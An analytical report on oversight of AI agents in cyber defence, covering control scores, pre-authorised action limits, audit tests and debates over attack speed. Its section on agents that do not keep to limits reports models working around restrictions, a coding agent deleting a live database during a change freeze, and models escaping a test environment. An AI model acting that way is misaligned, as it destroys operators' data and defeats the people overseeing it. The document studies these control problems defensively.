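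Japan's parliament passed an active cyber defence law in May 2025 that lets the police and the armed forces enter and disable servers used in serious attacks, including servers abroad. They must normally get prior approval from a new independent oversight commission, which is outside the operational chain, and they must consult the foreign minister before acting on a server in another country. If there is no time to ask the commission, they may act first and notify it afterwards. The law takes effect in stages up to 2027, so there is little experience of it yet.

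The emergency exception is the law's weak point because almost any attack can look urgent to the people fighting it. If officials treat every case as an emergency, the commission will only review actions after they have been taken. How often officials use the exception will be a good measure of whether the law is working.

Another limit of these rules is that they specify only who must authorise an operation as a whole. An official could validly authorise an operation in which an AI agent then takes hundreds of steps with no human in the loop. A rule for AI agents would have to define which steps must be referred back to a person, such as any move onto a network that the original approval did not list.

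### An attempt to measure control

Nayak and colleagues try to quantify meaningful human control. They score an operation from 0 to 1 on each of five dimensions, then add up the weighted scores. The table gives their scores for Stuxnet, a worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges; Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that kept access to some US critical infrastructure for at least five years; and a hypothetical defensive system.

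| Dimension | What earns full marks | Weight | Stuxnet | Volt Typhoon | Hypothetical defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | The state has studied the system's behaviour in all conditions of use | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Predict | The state can list the targets in advance | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Override | A designated operator can abort at any time | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
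| Time | Hours pass before an observed action becomes irreversible | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Audit | An outside body can review a log of every action | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| **Total** | | 1.00 | **0.44** | **0.66** | **0.91** |

For Stuxnet, the sum is 0.150 + 0.138 + 0.087 + 0.035 + 0.030, or 0.44. The pass mark depends on the target:

threshold = 0.70 × *π* + 0.30 × (1 − 1/*R*)

Here *π* is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is in fact civilian, and *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. The main case sets *π* at 0.85 and *R* at 15, which gives a threshold of 0.595 + 0.280 = 0.875. Only the hypothetical system meets it. All eleven real operations score below it, with Volt Typhoon the highest among them.

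The paper describes the weights, the threshold and the scores as illustrative, and notes that no court has adopted a ratio of 15. The conclusion that the real operations fail does not depend much on the weights, because each operation falls below the required level on all five dimensions. Each of Volt Typhoon's scores would have to rise by about 0.215 for it to pass.

A bigger problem is that the paper's table includes Volt Typhoon, which probably doesn't meet the paper's own definition of an autonomous cyber weapon. The definition requires a weapon to select its own targets and actions without real-time human approval, and the paper excludes the SolarWinds espionage campaign because people directed it. Yet Microsoft, which exposed Volt Typhoon in 2023, described human operators working hands-on-keyboard with tools already present on the victims' machines. Volt Typhoon's Override score is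 also hard to credit. The paper marks it down because aborting required a classified command channel, but outsiders have little way of knowing how a Chinese commander would have called the campaign off.

When public reports give no information on a dimension, the authors assign the lower score. This makes an operation more likely to fail, which favours their finding, although they say the opposite. To check their scores, they had three instances of a language model score the same cases separately. The instances agreed closely with one another and scored every real operation lower than the authors had. They also scored the hypothetical system at 0.80 to 0.82, below the pass mark, and the authors accept that their one example of adequate control may not qualify. Close agreement between copies of a model is weaker evidence than agreement between human experts.

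The threshold doesn't match the law very well. A commander who thought a target 85 per cent likely to be civilian should generally not attack it at all. For a target that is certainly civilian, such as an ordinary hospital, the formula sets a pass mark of 0.98. A perfectly controlled weapon, with a score of 1, would pass, but the attack would still be illegal. The paper does state that passing doesn't establish legality. It also shows that a system can reach 0.88 with an Override score of only 0.60 if it is perfect on everything else, and it therefore requires a check on each dimension as well as on the total. With those separate checks, the total adds little, and the five dimensions are more useful as a list of things to establish before anyone approves a system.

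Their search for a real defensive system to score may be more informative than the scores. Every government system they found in public sources detected threats and raised alerts, but an analyst kept authority over each action. Secret systems may differ, but governments still appear to follow the approval rule in defence.

### Review and authorisation before deployment

Nayak and colleagues also propose three legal changes. The first builds on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires member states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. They would apply this requirement explicitly to autonomous cyber weapons, with a review panel that includes an independent AI governance expert and a specialist in the law of war. The state would deposit the findings with the ICRC within 90 days of the weapon becoming ready for use. They say no state has publicly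 reviewed an AI cyber weapon. The United States is not a party to the protocol, though it reviews weapons under its own policy. States would also probably resist depositing findings that might help an enemy identify the weakness a weapon exploits.

Their draft treaty clause would make a state responsible for harm that its autonomous system causes within its authorised parameters, whether or not a person chose the target. The state could avoid responsibility by showing that the system had passed the threshold and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. That exception could leave victims worse off than they are under existing law, which generally holds a state responsible even when its organs exceed their authority.

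The third proposal would require a legislature, not just the executive, to authorise any autonomous cyber weapon whose possible targets include systems that civilians use, such as a power grid serving both a city and an army base. Legislators could ask in advance who can abort the weapon and what happens if it spreads. They could hardly approve individual strikes, so an official would still have to make that decision at the time.

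### What the delay costs

Every approval takes time, and critics of requiring one argue that an opponent will exploit the delay. Naming one official to decide, with a deputy on call, avoids some of the delay, but no arrangement can cut it to seconds unless the official approves without thinking.

Defenders of approval reply that serious actions are few and seldom urgent. Nobody seems to have counted them, but the cases support this fairly well. Hugging Face contained its intruder without touching anyone else's network. Stuxnet took years to prepare, as far as outsiders can tell, so waiting an hour for approval would have made no difference. To disable a foreign system, an attacker normally has to find a way in, learn how the system works and prepare the tools. AI may shorten that work considerably, but approval would become the main source of delay only if the work took minutes.

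The reply fails for actions that are both serious and urgent, which mostly occur on the defender's own systems. If malware is spreading through a hospital at three in the morning, disconnecting the wards could harm patients, but so could waiting for the duty manager to wake up. The electricity substation is a harder case because no person could answer within milliseconds. An approval rule for cases like these needs a default for when nobody answers. The sensible default is to do nothing when the action is a strike on someone else's network, but it may be to go ahead when the action is containment. In that case, somebody must set limits beforehand on what the software may do.

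## The case for setting the limits in advance

People who favour pre-authorised limits want an accountable person to decide, before an attack begins, which actions cannot wait for approval and which should. The software can then act at full speed within those limits. A hospital, for example, can decide on a weekday afternoon, with time to consult the wards, what its software may do at three in the morning.

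### The action envelope

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) calls such limits an "action envelope". Only reversible actions belong inside it. The software carries these out immediately, and people audit a sample later. Any other action waits for approval, and if it cannot wait, the software may not take it.

Under this last rule, if wiping a server that has no backup were the only way to stop some malware, the software would have to let the malware run until somebody answered the phone. A company that adopts the rule accepts occasional losses of this kind so that its own software never destroys a server by mistake.

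Ghanem sorts actions by five criteria: how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff can undo it, whether a competent person has time to review it, whether something independent of the acting software can check it, and how much an attacker could influence the information behind it. Blocking an internet address for an hour does well on most of these because the block expires by itself. Software may isolate a live server without a person's approval only if staff have tested automatic restoration. A senior person must always decide whether to retrain a detector on newly collected data, since an attacker may have planted some of the data.

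The detailed sorting rule is looser than the definition of the envelope. It lets software take an urgent action that is either reversible or independently checkable, so it could allow an irreversible action that has been well checked. The definition is safer because a good check makes mistakes rarer but doesn't help anyone recover from those that remain.

Two people share the oversight. A supervisor watches the software, can veto its actions or stop it, and audits the sample. This is a human-on-the-loop arrangement only while the supervisor is watching. An "accountable owner", who must come from outside the team that builds or runs the AI models, approves the envelope and every change to it, and answers for the results. Ghanem presents an argument but no experiment, and leaves each organisation to decide what counts as low or high on each criterion. The framework covers only software. Ghanem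 says physical systems need separate treatment because their operators often cannot undo an action.

### Limits borrowed from self-driving cars

Regulators can approve a self-driving car for only some conditions, such as motorways but not city streets. Engineers call the approved conditions the car's operational design domain. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts the idea to AI agents that defend networks, and sets out in more detail than Ghanem what an organisation would have to write down.

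The organisation begins with four lists, which cover its assets, the times at which an agent might act, the sensitivity of the data involved, and the possible responses. It then decides which combinations to permit:

permitted actions ⊆ assets × times × data × responses

The symbol ⊆ means that the permitted actions are a subset of all the combinations. Four classes of asset, four kinds of time, three levels of data and seven responses give 336 combinations to permit or forbid. The method can therefore allow an agent to isolate a test server during normal working hours but not during maintenance. The table simplifies the sample limits that Kang and colleagues give for a company's security operations centre.

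| List | The agent may act alone | The agent may not act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Test machines and sandboxed accounts | Access roles for live systems; services that customers use |
| Times | Supervised normal operation; quiet periods approved in advance | Maintenance, migrations, software releases and change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data and trade secrets |
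| Responses | Observe, alert, throttle, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the whole organisation; change security policy for several customers at once |

The organisation can state in advance the conditions under which the limits loosen. For example, it might temporarily allow the agent to isolate a live server if there is a severe sign of ransomware and fresh proof that the relevant systems are trustworthy. Someone other than the agent should rate the severity, because otherwise the agent could loosen its own limits.

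The agent is always in one of four control states. In the advisory state, it proposes an action and a person decides. In the reversible state, it takes actions alone, but only those that staff can roll back within a fixed time, such as quarantining one machine for a few minutes. The high-impact state covers actions that need authorisation in advance and a review afterwards, such as freezing the account that a critical program runs under. In the halt state, the agent stops and loses almost all its authority. Alarms, overrides and failed updates move it between states.

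Kang and colleagues then turn human oversight into a number:

*P* = the probability that a qualified person overrides the agent within the allowed time

The value of *P* depends on the control state and the time. An organisation can estimate it from records of how quickly staff acknowledged past alerts, whether the override channel was working, and who was on call. For example, a centre might allow five minutes for an override and run 40 unannounced drills on weekday afternoons and 40 on weekend nights. If staff override in time in 38 of the afternoon drills and 14 of the night drills, *P* is 0.95 on weekday afternoons and 0.35 on weekend nights.

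It isn't obvious what the centre should do about the 0.35. Putting the agent into the advisory state at night would be consistent, but nobody would be there to read its advice, and attacks can peak outside working hours, as the one on Hugging Face did on a Saturday. Paying for a night shift would raise *P*. It would be cheaper to permit only actions that expire on their own before morning.

### Four tests

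An organisation that claims to work this way has to pass four tests.

The logging test measures whether investigators can reconstruct each of the agent's decisions from records that the agent cannot rewrite. These records must include the alerts the agent received, the model version it used, its confidence and the commands it ran. By default, an organisation passes if at least 95 per cent of the required records are available after an incident.

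The organisation measures how long people take to override the agent, and at least 95 per cent of overrides must arrive within the allowed time. Two people must also approve high-impact actions that affect identities or customer-facing systems. A quick override shows that someone could stop the agent, but not that they would have recognised the mistake.

Staff must rehearse the rollback and time the recovery from the start of the rollback until the system is safe again. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act until a retest succeeds.

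Finally, a qualified operator must be able to halt the agent through at least two independent channels. Halting must also reduce the agent's access. An emergency account that bypasses the usual controls, for example, could give an attacker a new way in.

These tests are among the seven conditions of what Kang and colleagues call a "safe harbour". The others include independent testing, prompt security updates, and incident reports to a registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days. Meeting the conditions would give a company evidence that it took proper care, but not immunity from lawsuits.

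### A file migration mistaken for ransomware

Kang and colleagues apply the method to an invented incident. An agent detects that a critical application server is renaming a large number of files, as ransomware does when it encrypts them. The agent cuts the server off from the network, ends its users' sessions and freezes the account the application runs under. The renaming was in fact part of a bulk file migration that the company had approved, and the agent's response leaves customers without a service.

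An auditor finds that the logs are complete, a person could have overridden the agent in time, and the rollback works. But the check on limits fails, because nobody had told the agent that a migration was under way, and the company should not have let it act alone without that information.

The auditor then combines the findings in a score for how far the company that deployed the agent is accountable:

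*L* = *α* × (1 if the action broke the limits, otherwise 0) + *β* × (1 − *P*) + *γ* × (1 if the safe harbour failed, otherwise 0)

The company or its regulator chooses the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*. If each is 1 and *P* is 0.95, the score is 1 + 0.05 + 0 = 1.05. If the action had been within the limits, the score would have been 0.05. The formula doesn't include how quickly the server came back, so rollbacks of two and ten minutes give the same score as long as both meet the agreed time.

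That is a sensible feature of the score. Rolling back the isolation restores the server, but customers have already lost service for a while, and the agent would probably do the same thing at the next migration because it still has no access to the migration schedule. Kang and colleagues therefore propose changes that address the cause. The agent should drop to the advisory state whenever information about planned changes is missing, need two independent signs of ransomware before it contains anything, and lose its authority if it keeps making this mistake on the same class of critical systems. They also assign part of the responsibility to the supplier and to the infrastructure provider.

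Two careful auditors could score this incident differently, which is a problem for a method meant to settle who was at fault. The audit classes the incident as reversible, but the paper lists freezing an account on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action. Under that class, an action affecting a customer-facing service would have needed two people's approval, and the override check would have failed as well. The sample limits also forbid an agent to isolate such a service alone, whether or not a migration is under way.

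Kang and colleagues wrote and scored the evaluation scenarios themselves, and they took no measurements in a working security centre. They have shown that the method can produce a verdict, but not that it would prevent outages or that staff could keep the lists up to date. They say an organisation would have to set the weights and pass marks from its own drills, incident records, and trials in which the agent runs without acting.

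### Four principles for infrastructure

Yazdinejad and colleagues identified the gap between the speed of machines and the speed of oversight, and they propose four principles for closing it in critical infrastructure such as electricity grids.

The principle of bounded autonomy requires an operator to declare what its software may do on its own. The declaration lists the actions the software may take, such as isolating part of a data network, and the equipment it may alter only with emergency authorisation, such as protection relays. It also sets a time limit after which a person must renew the software's authority, and specifies a safe fallback if sensors fail or confidence drops. An operator does not meet the principle if it leaves out a class of action or cannot trace each action to an authorised policy.

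The second principle sets thresholds for human intervention. The software must involve a person, and restrict what it does meanwhile, if any one of four conditions holds:

*t* > *T*, or confidence < *τ*C, or risk > *τ*R, or outside effect > *τ*X

Here *t* is how long the software has been acting alone and *T* is the longest it may do so. The other symbols are thresholds for its confidence that it has found an attack, the risk of damage, and the effect on other organisations. Suppose the software is about to isolate a network segment three minutes into a ten-minute limit. Its confidence is 97 per cent and the risk is low, but a neighbouring operator shares the segment, and the effect on that operator alone is enough to require a person.

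This rule is hardest to apply in the case that motivates the proposal. Isolating a substation within milliseconds may well affect a neighbour, so the software would have to involve a person who cannot answer in time. Yazdinejad and colleagues let the software shift to a safe mode with reduced authority instead of waiting. What happens to the substation then depends on the safe mode, so engineers would have to design it as carefully as the response it replaces.

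Under the audit principle, logs must be cryptographically protected against tampering and let outsiders reconstruct what the software detected, how it assessed the evidence and what it did. Under the principle of cross-border coordination, operators should notify neighbours whom an automatic response may affect, agree on channels beforehand, and use the same terms and audit standards. A response that takes milliseconds may come before the notification, but the neighbour can still learn from it that the disturbance came from a defensive measure.

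Kang and colleagues also cover limits and logs, but they say little about neighbours abroad. Yazdinejad and colleagues say less about testing whether a person could intervene. Neither proposal is supported by evidence from use.

### What official guidance adds

Governments have published advice that overlaps with these proposals. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced a second document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the cyber agencies of all the Five Eyes countries wrote together. It covers AI agents in general and contains little about their use for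 defence.

| Principle | Yazdinejad and colleagues | Agents, May 2026 (Australian Signals Directorate) | Industrial systems, December 2025 (CISA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded autonomy | Permitted actions, forbidden equipment, time limits, safe fallback | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only; minimum permissions | Little active control by AI without a human in the loop |
| Human intervention | Any one of four thresholds | Approval before high-impact actions; agents stop and ask when uncertain | Safety thresholds at which an operator steps in |
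| Audit | Outsiders can reconstruct each action | Full logs that agents cannot alter | Logs that distinguish AI actions from those of people and other machines |
| Cross-border coordination | Notices to neighbours; shared standards | Shared information about threats | Voluntary sharing of information about incidents |

The agencies are more cautious than the researchers. Taken literally, the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks would keep an agent from isolating a live server, even within limits approved in advance. The agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake would do serious damage, such as system resets, connections out of the network and the deletion of critical records. They also insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is necessary.

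The agencies go further in their advice on industrial systems, saying that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. They also advise against letting AI control equipment by itself, partly because it may be too slow for the strict timing that a control process needs. This is almost the reverse of the argument that only AI is fast enough. They recommend returning to conventional automation or manual control if an AI system performs badly, so a simple protective device can keep its millisecond response while the AI advises.

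In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) addressed defence directly, saying that agents could greatly strengthen defenders. It advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses, set explicit limits on what agents may plan and carry out, and widen their autonomy only as evidence of their reliability grows. It also said that people should approve higher-risk actions and be able to interrupt an agent, and that organisations should be able to reverse its actions where necessary. This comes close to the action envelope, although the agencies give no numbers. None of this advice is binding, and the December document states that following it is voluntary.

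The official texts give the least guidance on cross-border effects. They encourage organisations to share information, but they do not call for a grid operator to agree with its foreign neighbour on which automatic responses are acceptable.

### Situations that nobody listed

The migration example shows how easily a list of limits can miss something. Kang and colleagues give another example that is harder to anticipate. Maintenance leaves a company's clocks slightly wrong, and because employees' one-time login codes depend on the time, many codes fail at once. An agent mistakes the failures for an attacker trying stolen passwords in bulk. The agent then revokes credentials across the whole organisation, locking out the staff.

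One reply is to forbid any action that hasn't been expressly permitted. That protects against unlisted actions, but the agent can still take a permitted action in a situation the rules don't cover. Telling the agent to ask when it is unsure helps only sometimes, because it may confidently mistake a clock error for an attack.

Limits on the size of an effect are more robust because nobody has to foresee the cause. If an agent may lock at most 20 accounts an hour in a company of 5,000, it can lock out only 0.4 per cent of the staff in the first hour, whether the cause is a clock error, a faulty update or something else. Kang and colleagues also recommend milder responses to a burst of failed logins, such as slowing login attempts or asking for further proof of identity, and approval by two people for any high-impact action on identities. A cap also slows the response to a real intrusion. If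 an intruder controls 400 accounts, an agent limited to 20 an hour needs 20 hours to lock them, unless a person raises the cap.

Limits set in advance cannot replace human judgement in strange situations, but they can keep the damage small until someone can exercise that judgement. This works well for accounts and laptops, but less well where even the smallest possible action is serious, such as disconnecting the only line to a hospital.

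### Attackers who learn the limits

Attackers can study fixed limits and exploit them. An intruder who discovers that defensive software isolates any machine that renames 1,000 files in a minute can avoid isolation by renaming only 900. An intruder who wants to cause an outage can exceed the limit on each of the company's servers so that the software disconnects them. Attackers might also manipulate the information on which the limits depend. If the agent drops to the advisory state during planned migrations, someone with access to the calendar could schedule a false migration.

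Ghanem adds that defences built on the same AI model tend to share weaknesses, so a trick that works against one company may work against many. This is why exposure to attackers is one of the five criteria. The more easily an attacker can manipulate the evidence for an action, the less freedom the software should have to take that action.

Defenders can make the limits harder to exploit. Two independent signs of ransomware are harder to fake than one. If blocks expire and the software can isolate only a few servers at a time, an intruder gains less by provoking it. The company can also keep exact thresholds secret and change them occasionally, although a patient intruder may still find them by experiment. The planned-change calendar needs the same protection as the agent, because anyone who can edit it can partly control the agent.

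These measures don't remove the objection, but it applies to every alternative too. An attacker can learn that a company's manager approves everything after midnight, or can hide one real alert among thousands of false ones. An AI agent with no fixed limits would be harder to predict, for defenders as well as attackers. A company should therefore let software take an action alone only if the company could survive an attacker triggering it on purpose.

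### Limits that widen under pressure

Each approval step takes time, and its benefit is invisible on the many days when nothing goes wrong, so managers always have a reason to widen the limits. Ghanem expects oversight to slide gradually from approving actions to watching them and then to reading about them afterwards, partly because people stop checking a system that is usually right.

Limits can also widen without anyone deciding to widen them. The agencies' May guidance describes a scenario in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, when it installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits access the company never decided to give that tool, and changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert.

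Ghanem proposes recording each widening of the limits as a decision, under the name of the person who made it. That makes responsibility clear later but does little to prevent widening at the time, since a person who refuses to widen a limit may get the blame for the next slow response. Expiry dates are a stronger check. If authority lapses unless someone renews it, as Yazdinejad and colleagues propose, the limits narrow when nobody is paying attention. The agencies similarly recommend credentials that expire when a task ends, and would forbid agents to change their own privileges.

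In Kang and colleagues' framework, a failed rollback rehearsal suspends the agent's authority to act, and repeated false positives can too. If a company's records show a dozen expansions of the agent's authority in a year and no suspensions, either the software is excellent or nobody is applying the tests.

Limits on autonomy can widen without oversight having failed. The Australian advice to expand autonomy as confidence grows assumes that they will, and it would be wasteful to keep approving an action that has worked safely a thousand times. But the evidence for widening a limit should concern the specific action it covers. A thousand successful laptop isolations provide very little evidence that software should revoke an administrator's credentials.

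### Agents that do not keep to the limits

Setting limits in advance works only if the software stays within them. Software that follows fixed rules does so unless it has a bug, but an AI agent chooses its own steps and may find a way around an obstacle. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes Anthropic's October 2026 report that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had warned that agents may exploit loopholes and that poorly enforced boundaries make unsafe actions more likely.

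How well a limit works depends largely on what enforces it. Ghanem recounts a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live production database during a declared freeze on changes. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to make changes. A snapshot made it possible to recover the database. The platform's supplier responded by separating test data from live data, improving its rollback and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

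Defenders can apply the same lesson by denying the agent direct access to the controls. The agent sends a request, such as "isolate laptop 12", to a small separate program. That program checks the request against the list of permitted actions and the hourly cap, then carries it out or refuses it. A misbehaving agent can still make bad choices from the list, but it cannot add to it. The May guidance similarly calls for constraints that agents cannot override and a fresh check of identity and authority for each request.

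The guidance also suggests using a second AI agent to check new tasks against policy. This is useful only if the two agents make different mistakes. Ghanem proposes measuring this for any pair of AI systems by dividing the checker's miss rate on the other system's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted errors. If the checker misses 30 per cent of the agent's own errors but only 10 per cent of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the two probably share blind spots. The company wants a ratio near 1. Two products from different suppliers may still fail the test, because suppliers train their models on much of the same public material.

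Separate enforcement may not contain a very capable agent. The Australian Signals Directorate reports that in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models left their test environment partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against dangerous cyber activity for that test, so it is a poor guide to how often a deployed product would break out. It does show that a technical barrier can fail because of flaws in its own software. A defensive agent is particularly hard to contain because it needs to understand attacks and have some access to the company's most important controls.

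For simple, urgent responses, a company can avoid the problem by using a fixed rule instead of an agent. Where choosing between responses does require an agent, the halt has to work from outside the AI system. Ghanem argues that if an attacker has compromised that system, every check running on it may be compromised too, and an external halt is the only control left. Staff can practise the halt in drills, but a drill in which the agent stops when told does not show whether they could stop an agent that had found a way to keep running.

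## How fast attacks move, and the case that the speed is overstated

Automatic response, human approval and limits set in advance are all ways to deal with attacks that move faster than people. Sceptics ask how often such attacks happen, and whether AI has made them more common. One sceptic is Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017. On his site MalwareTech in September 2026, he rejected the claims he hears from security vendors that AI has brought attackers to "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them.

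### Fast attacks before AI

Much of Hutchins's evidence is a history of worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without human direction. In 1988 the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, a rate at which one infected machine becomes more than a thousand in 85 seconds. The worm reached almost every machine it could infect in under ten minutes.

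Slammer needed no intelligence to do this. The worm fit into one small packet of data, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, and sent copies of itself to random addresses without waiting for a reply. No security team could have approved a response in time. But Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, and a network that blocked the one port the worm used could not be infected from outside.

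WannaCry spread through the file-sharing system built into Windows. Hutchins estimates that it reached between 3 and 16 million computers, but it encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand because he activated its kill switch, a web address that the program checked before doing any damage. The worm spread too fast for anyone to stop it one computer at a time, and one person could limit it in a matter of hours only because its makers had left the switch in.

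Language models are slow compared with worms such as WannaCry. Hutchins writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". The agent that broke into Hugging Face averaged one action every 20 seconds.

This history undermines the idea that AI made attacks fast, but it also confirms that some attacks are too fast for people. It therefore supports preparation rather than human approval. The flyingpenguin blog post *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* lists the defences that Hutchins recommends, including dividing a network into segments so that one infected machine cannot reach the rest, giving each computer a different administrator password, and changing credentials often so that stolen ones stop working. The list also includes automatic quarantine, so Hutchins and the advocates of automatic response disagree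 mostly about whether the software needs AI.

His claim that most attackers have not taken up generative AI is weaker. He argues that criminals can already buy finished tools that work better, and he bases this on more than a decade of studying their infrastructure. flyingpenguin accepts his remedies but objects that nobody else can check what he saw. It also cites session logs that the research group OALABS published in June, which show an amateur in Addis Ababa using commercial AI tools to breach at least 14 companies.

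In late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap AI models with software designed for authorised security testing, which made them faster and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Three weeks earlier, Richard Horne, who heads the agency, had said the danger came from old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The reported rise also suggests that Hutchins was wrong, or soon out of date, about adoption, but his advice to fix the basics has held up.

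### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, gives a more theoretical reason for doubt. Attackers have to get into a system and manipulate it unnoticed, which takes deception, while defenders have to detect them. He argues that AI models are good at finding patterns in large amounts of data but poor at original deception, so they make attacks faster and cheaper without making them much more likely to achieve what the attacker wanted. He expects the gap between how much AI helps defenders and how much it helps attackers to widen as the stakes rise, because the best-defended targets require the most cunning and the largest organisations have the most data for models to learn from.

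In one of his cases, a small group used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. The group had to guide the models through more than 1,000 prompts, so the attack could go only as fast as people could type them. A month earlier, hackers working without AI had taken more than 15 times as much data from the same government. A large theft therefore did not require AI, though a fair test of AI's effectiveness would also compare the two groups' skill and size.

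Maschmeyer extends the argument in *AI in Cyber Conflict*, an essay for a military audience published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative. An AI agent that tries thousands of actions in a few days makes a lot of noise, which raises the risk of discovery. A human operator could keep it quiet, but the attack would then lose the speed gained from automation. His example is Hugging Face, which he says detected its intruder almost instantly. But noise helps a defender only if a person or program acts on it. The company's tools did pick up parts of the attack early, yet the agent kept working for days.

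Maschmeyer says his theory depends on both sides adopting AI, defenders installing their patches, and the technology not developing in a way that removes its present weaknesses. He expects small organisations that cannot afford good defences to suffer more attacks even if he is right about large ones.

Newer models are also better at the harder parts of an attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 39 per cent of the hard tasks, against 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate set of longer attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent. Neither model solved any task in the top "elite" category. These results make Maschmeyer's claim that models add little beyond simple, repetitive work harder to defend than it was in April, although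 finding flaws is a different skill from staying hidden.

Dave Chismon of the NCSC reaches the opposite conclusion from Maschmeyer, largely because he looks at organisations rather than models. Martin reports that Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The two views are compatible if AI is better suited to defence but defenders are slower to use it.

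Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine established arguments for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one, and asked how AI might change each. He found no single answer. Several of the arguments concern speed:

- An attack usually has to pass through several stages in order, so its slowest stage sets the pace. If AI cuts six weeks of reconnaissance to a day but the attacker must still wait two weeks for an employee to open an email, the attack takes over two weeks.
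- Shortening an attack from months to days helps the attacker even if defenders speed up more, because the defender gets less warning and the attack can fit into a short crisis.
- Defenders can slow things down on their own network. They already lock an account after too many wrong passwords, and they could hold up large file transfers or mass encryption until a person approves.
- Attackers are already fast, so defenders may have more to gain from acceleration, especially in installing fixes widely.

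Scale can matter as much as speed. If one attempted intrusion in 100 succeeds, a company that faces 100 attempts a year can expect one break-in. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,000, the company has to cut the success rate to one in 1,000 to keep the expected number of break-ins at one, even if no single attempt moves any faster. But each failed attempt also gives defenders another chance to discover the attacker's methods. Lohn calls his assessments preliminary, and he wrote them well before the current models appeared.

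### Four intervals behind the word "speed"

People who argue about the speed of attacks often quote figures for different things. In an invented case, a software maker discloses a flaw at 9 a.m. on Monday. At 2 p.m. on Tuesday an intruder uses it to enter a company's web server, and at 2:29 the intruder reaches a second machine. An alarm goes off at 2:40, and the security team isolates both machines at 3:10. Left alone, the intruder would have started copying the customer database at 5 p.m.

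This case contains four intervals:

- disclosure of the flaw to its exploitation, which took 29 hours
- first access to spread inside the network, which took 29 minutes
- first access to damage, which would have taken three hours
- detection to containment, which took 30 minutes

A headline that attackers now need only minutes could refer to any of the first three, and each puts pressure on a different decision.

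### From disclosure to exploitation

Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation. According to Zero Day Clock's *The Collapse*, the median fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 days in 2021, six days in 2023 and four hours in 2024. In 2025 it was zero, because attackers exploited most of the flaws in the data before disclosure. Organisations, meanwhile, take about 20 days to test and install a patch.

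A shrinking interval is plausible because a patch shows what changed. An attacker can compare the program before and after the patch to work out where the flaw was. Halvar Flake built a tool for this in 2004. The Clock's makers say AI can now do the comparison and write a working attack in minutes.

The size of the fall is much less certain than its direction. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, points out that the site defines its measure in two ways. In one place the clock stops when somebody exploits the flaw, and in another when an exploit becomes available, which can happen long before anyone uses it. The site's disclosure dates are also often wrong, because the public catalogue it relies on does not record when a flaw first became known. A wrong date can make a flaw appear to have been exploited before disclosure when it was not. The Clock's count of flaws exploited before disclosure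 in 2024 was 320, compared with 89 in the database Jericho works on. That database is a commercial product that competes with the Clock's sources, so he has an interest in the comparison, but his objections about definitions do not depend on it.

The whole trend rests on about 3,500 pairs of flaws and exploits. The early figures may be the least reliable, because few people were systematically recording exploitation in 2018. If the Clock groups flaws by year of disclosure, the recent figures may also be distorted, because not enough time has passed for a flaw from 2025 to show a delay of 771 days.

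Other data show a slower fall in the time to exploitation. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) reports figures from Rapid7, a security vendor, which confirmed that 146 newly disclosed serious flaws were exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The mean time to exploitation fell from 61 days to 28.5. The median time until CISA added a flaw to its public list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to five, but CISA may list a flaw well after it is first exploited. By contrast, Tom's Hardware puts the Clock's mean for 2026 at just over a day.

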